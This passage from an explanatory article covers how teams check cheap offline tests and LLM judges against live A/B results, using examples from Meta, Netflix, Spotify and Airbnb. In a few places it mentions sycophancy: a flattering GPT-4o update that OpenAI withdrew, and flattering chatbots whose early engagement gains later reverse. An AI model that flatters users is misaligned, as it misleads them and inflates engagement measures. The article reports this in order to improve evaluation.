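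A developer may also make the opposite mistake and reject a model that scored poorly but that users would have liked. This mistake is even harder to see because nobody outside the company ever tries the model.

Estimating how often models score well and then disappoint users requires a complete list of releases, including the uneventful ones. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it has published a detailed account of the tests and how they failed only for the update it withdrew. Meta's report on its social chatbots comes closer, because it gives offline and live results for all eight versions tested after launch. But it covers only one product, and engagement is one of the measures that can make a flattering model look better than it is.

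## How can a team check a cheap test before relying on it?

A team can compare the test's predictions about past changes with what happened when users received them. The team usually needs at least a few dozen changes to learn much, and the result applies only to changes of the same kind.

### Keeping a record

The team first decides what the test is for, such as choosing between edits to a system prompt. It then records every change it tries in a live experiment, along with the predicted effect, the measured effect on users, both margins of error and the kind of change. It also notes which judge and prompts it used, because a new judge makes it a different test. Occasionally it should run a live experiment on a randomly chosen change that the cheap test rejected. Otherwise the team won't find out about good changes that the test rejected.

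Next, the team settles on its test before new results arrive. Suppose it tries 20 useless proxies on ten past launches. Each has about a 5% chance of being right on at least eight, so if their errors are independent, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one will do that well. The team therefore has to judge its chosen proxy on later launches, as Li and colleagues did at Meta.

The team then counts right, wrong and withheld predictions separately. A withheld prediction means the team has to run a live experiment, while a wrong one can lead to a bad release. The team should also compare the test with a very simple rule, such as always predicting an improvement. If eight of the last ten launches helped users, that rule would have been right eight times.

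Finally, the team repeats the check after each change in training. If the team has started training models to raise the proxy score, earlier checks are no longer good evidence that the proxy predicts late-stage results.

### How many past launches are enough?

A proxy that was right on eight launches out of ten may be no better than flipping a coin, which would be right on at least eight about 5% of the time.

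A high correlation over ten launches is stronger evidence but still imprecise. To find its margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation r to

z = ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n launches. A correlation of 0.95, the figure for Meta's predictor of "love" reactions over ten versions, gives a z of 1.83 and a standard error of 0.38. The 95% interval for z is 1.09 to 2.57, which converts back to correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. The table gives 95% intervals for three possible results:

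| Past launches | 80% of calls right | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% to 97% | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| 30 | 61% to 92% | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

If a proxy's true accuracy is 65%, a team needs about 85 launches for an 80% chance of showing that it is more accurate than a coin flip. These figures assume that the launches are independent. Several candidates compared with the same control group provide less evidence than the same number of independent launches.

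A handful of past experiments may be too few to show whether a proxy predicts live results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares the rate at which an LLM judge expected programmers to reject suggestions with the rate at which they dismissed them in live use. The correlation was 0.38 for one generation of the model and 0.62 for the next. Even if each figure came from ten experiments, the 95% intervals would be roughly −0.33 to 0.81 and −0.02 to 0.90. These intervals overlap and both include zero, so the proxy may have improved, stayed the same or never worked.

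A team that wants to skip some live experiments needs a longer record of offline and live results. Schultzberg derives a rule under which the team releases a change if its offline gain is large enough, rejects it if its offline loss is large enough, and otherwise runs an A/B test. In one example, offline effects explain 60% of the variance in live effects, and the team accepts a 10% risk of being wrong. It can then release changes that gain more than 2.94 points offline and reject those that lose more than 3.02. The other 80% of changes still need an A/B test.

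The limits come from past launches, so they can be wrong. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 records of 100 past changes each and 1,000 records of 400. The target was for at most 5% of releases to be harmful or useless. The resulting rule missed that target for 20% of the 100-change records and 6% of the 400-change records. The simulation also assumed that the statistical model was correct, which a real team can't count on.

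Once such a rule is in use, the team has no live results for the changes it releases without a live experiment, so it can't tell if the offline test stops working for large gains. Schultzberg therefore recommends running live experiments on a random share of these changes anyway.

### Choosing and combining proxies

With a long enough record, a team can also use it to choose between proxies. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

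quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/spread)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, noise is the variance of the error in measuring the proxy, and spread is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments. A proxy can score badly because it measures the wrong thing or because it is too noisy.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. In an invented example, expert grades have a ρ of 0.9, but their noise is four times their spread. An LLM judge has a ρ of 0.6, but its noise is half its spread. The expert grades have a quality of 0.9/√5 = 0.40 and the judge 0.6/√1.5 = 0.49, so the judge is the better choice. With ten times as many answers, the noise in both falls to a tenth, and the expert grades become the better choice, with a quality of 0.76 against the judge's 0.59.

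Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several proxies into a weighted average and choose the weights that give the highest quality. They tested this on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, fitting the weights on some tests and checking them on others:

| Proxy | Share of tests with a significant result | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| New combination | 18% | 0.30 |
| Older way of combining | 18% | 0.28 |
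| First measure alone | 6% | 0.17 |
| Second measure alone | 37% | 0.26 |
| Third measure alone | 17% | 0.03 |

The new combination was the best, with a quality of 0.30. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, it would get the direction right only about 60% of the time, though many of its errors would involve changes too small to matter much. The third measure was almost useless, although experts had picked all three because they thought them relevant to users' long-term satisfaction.

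An ordinary correlation between past results can make a proxy look better than it is. Suppose the group that gets the new version happens to include unusually active people. Their clicks this week and their visits next month will both be high, even if the change did nothing. A team can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users in two and measuring the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other.

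In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Chou, Gray and colleagues used a similar split to compare whole decision rules at Netflix. They picked each experiment's winner using some of its users and measured the winner's gain on the rest, which removes the winner's curse. They estimated that a new rule would have raised the total gain over 123 past A/B tests by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

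Sometimes a team can measure the real outcome in a live experiment, but the measurement is too noisy to rely on alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) gives a formula for averaging the outcome with a more sensitive proxy. The formula gives the outcome more weight as the experiment grows, so when the outcome of a large experiment contradicts the proxy, the team should usually trust the outcome. A company with a good proxy should also run more experiments and make them smaller.

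### Predicting long-term outcomes

A surrogate index is a formula that predicts a late outcome from several early measurements. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), Netflix researchers tested one on 200 A/B tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 new versions in total. They predicted each member's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14:

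predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Y₁ is the member's outcome on the first day, Y₂ on the second, and so on. The researchers fitted the β's to earlier data, then subtracted the control group's average prediction from the new version's.

They report that the index's two-week predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the two-month measurements about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 79% of the two-month results showed no significant effect, so an index that never found one would have agreed 79% of the time. The 95% figure may also be slightly too high. The index found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, compared with 79% for the two-month measurements, so the two must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.

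Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant gain after two months, and none were significantly worse. They included 65% of all the versions with a significant two-month gain. Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find as many improvements with the index as with two-month tests, but it could run up to four times as many in the same period.

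Some agreement was inevitable, because the first two weeks are part of the two months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that an early reading of the same measure is often hard to improve on as a predictor of the long-term result, and that short-term and long-term effects are rarely in opposite directions.

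They named exceptions, including changes to content quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls for a random group of users, and the biggest effects came from no longer filtering clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

### What carries over to language models

A team building a chatbot can keep the same kind of record and correct it for noise in the same way. An offline test on fixed prompts has the advantage of sharing no users with the live experiment, so chance differences between groups of users cannot create a false correlation.

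Netflix's 95%, though, is little evidence of how well an LLM judge would predict later results. The index used real members' early behaviour to predict the same behaviour later. The equivalent for a chatbot would be predicting two months of use from two weeks in an A/B test. A judge's score of a written answer is a much less direct measure of later use.

Language-model teams also have fewer comparable experiments. The workshop's participants generally agreed that an index works well for only one class of experiment and can go out of date. An index built on notification experiments could mislead a team that changes how posts are ranked. Replacing a chatbot's model and editing its system prompt probably differ as much as those two kinds of change do. A team also needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many large platforms don't have that many. A flattering chatbot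 could produce gains in the first weeks that later reverse, as unfiltered clickbait does.

The index idea is easier to apply when the target is an expensive grade rather than a late outcome. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a cheap judge to score every answer and an expensive grader to score a small sample. They fit a curve that predicts the expensive score from the cheap one, optionally adjusting for the answer's length. For each new model, they use the expensive grader on another small sample to check that the curve's average error is still zero.

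Suppose the curve predicts an average grade of 0.70 for a new model, but 100 grades from the expensive evaluation average 0.62. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of 0.03. The gap of 0.08 is too large to be due to chance, so the team has to refit the curve before using it on this model.

Landesberg and Narayan tested five systems on 4,961 arena prompts. The method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost, using expensive grades for 5% of the sample. The check also flagged a system they had told to be unhelpful. But the expensive grades came from GPT-5 rather than users, so the experiment shows only that a cheap judge can substitute for a better one.

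### Warning signs before a launch

Two proxies that usually agree may suddenly disagree, as the win rates on user and internal traffic did for version 12 of Meta's social chatbot. A team can't tell from this alone which proxy is wrong, but the disagreement is a good reason to collect human judgments before launching.

The first check on an LLM judge is to run it again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) did this with four judges whose model versions stayed fixed. Depending on the judge, between a fifth and three quarters of its leaderboard was within its own noise. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht reports that the same judge's scores at Airbnb moved by about 1% between runs, while the real improvements were 1% to 3%. Airbnb now stores the judge's scores and reuses them whenever an answer has not changed, which makes comparisons repeatable but also preserves any mistakes in those scores.

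The next check is to repeat the test with a different judge. Saberidokht argues that a statistically significant difference isn't worth shipping on if it reverses with another judge. That is a sensible minimum requirement, but meeting it is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five model judges from three companies on 4,000 pairs of answers that arena visitors had already voted on. The Kendall correlation between a judge's ranking of nine models and the voters' ranking was between 0.17 and 0.89, depending on the judge. Two cheap judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched the voters better than the larger Claude models did, so price is a poor guide to which judge will agree with users.

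For 23 pairs of models, the voters had a clear favourite:

| Judges | Conclusions reached | Conclusions that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite didn't help because both made the same mistake. A team with no human votes couldn't tell whether its two judges shared a mistake.

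A small number of human votes can identify the favourite in a pair when the preference is clear. In each of the 23 pairs, the favourite won at least 60% of the votes. For 15 of them, 25 votes were enough to identify it at least 95% of the time, and no pair needed more than 100. To detect a 52% win rate, a team would need about 4,900 votes.

Testers' doubts, like those OpenAI's testers had about the flattering version of GPT-4o, are hard to weigh against good test results. A team can treat such doubts as another proxy and record them before each launch. Suppose testers had doubts about 8 of 40 launches, and 5 of those 8 disappointed users, compared with 4 of the other 32. The risk of disappointing users would then be 63% when testers had doubts and 13% when they didn't, a large enough difference to justify delaying a release for more tests.

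### Offline tests as a funnel

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends running offline tests before live experiments, not instead of them. Only about 12% of the company's A/B tests lead to a released improvement, so removing weak candidates first can help a lot.

The idea of a funnel comes from *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024). The paper distinguishes verification, which checks whether a change does what its designers intended, from validation, which checks whether it helps users. It also distinguishes necessary conditions for success from sufficient ones. If a search engine for music and podcasts returns only music, it fails a necessary condition, and the team can drop it without asking any users. A version that returns both meets that condition, but users may still dislike it.

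Suppose 12 of 100 ideas are good, and an offline filter removes half of the bad ones and one of the good ones. This leaves 44 bad ideas and 11 good ones, so the share of live experiments that succeed rises from 12% to 20%.

Using a cheap test as a filter does harm if good versions of a model can fail it. According to Spotify, the coding company Qodo saw no improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 in its offline tests, although the model had become much better at longer tasks. A team that used those tests as a filter would have rejected the model.

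Live experiments also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to avoid harming secondary measures such as crash rates and session length, and no offline test had flagged those problems. After each experiment, Spotify recommends running the judge on the answers that users received. If the judge gave the better rating to the version that users liked less, the team has a specific error to study.

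### How many candidates should go forward?

The answer depends on how accurate the cheap test is, what a live experiment costs and how much a better product is worth. Suppose that a team has ten candidates and a cheap test with a decision accuracy of 70%. If scores are normally distributed, that is a correlation of 0.59. The team sends the top few to live experiments, which for simplicity measure quality exactly, and releases the best. The table gives the average quality of that winner, in standard deviations above the average candidate:

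| Candidates sent forward | Quality of the winner | Gain from sending more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | – |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.06 for the last five |

Suppose one standard deviation of quality is worth $100,000, a live experiment costs $10,000 and a cheap test costs $200. Testing a third candidate live adds about $13,000 in value, but testing a fourth adds only $7,000. The team should therefore test three live, at a total cost of $32,000 including cheap tests of all ten candidates. Testing all ten live would cost $100,000 and add only $17,000 in value over testing three.

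If the team could produce 20 candidates, run the cheap test on all of them and still send three forward, the winner's quality would rise to about 1.6, for $34,000 in tests. That is slightly better than testing all ten original candidates live, though the $34,000 leaves out the cost of producing ten more.

With the same prices, the team would send six candidates forward if the test were useless, with 50% accuracy, but only one if it were 90% accurate. The live experiment would then only check that this one candidate is better than the current product.

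If a team's proxy has correctly predicted eight of ten launches, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 44% to 97%, so the team can't yet tell how reliable the proxy is. The team has reason to send a few extra candidates to live testing at first, because each result also adds to the proxy's track record.
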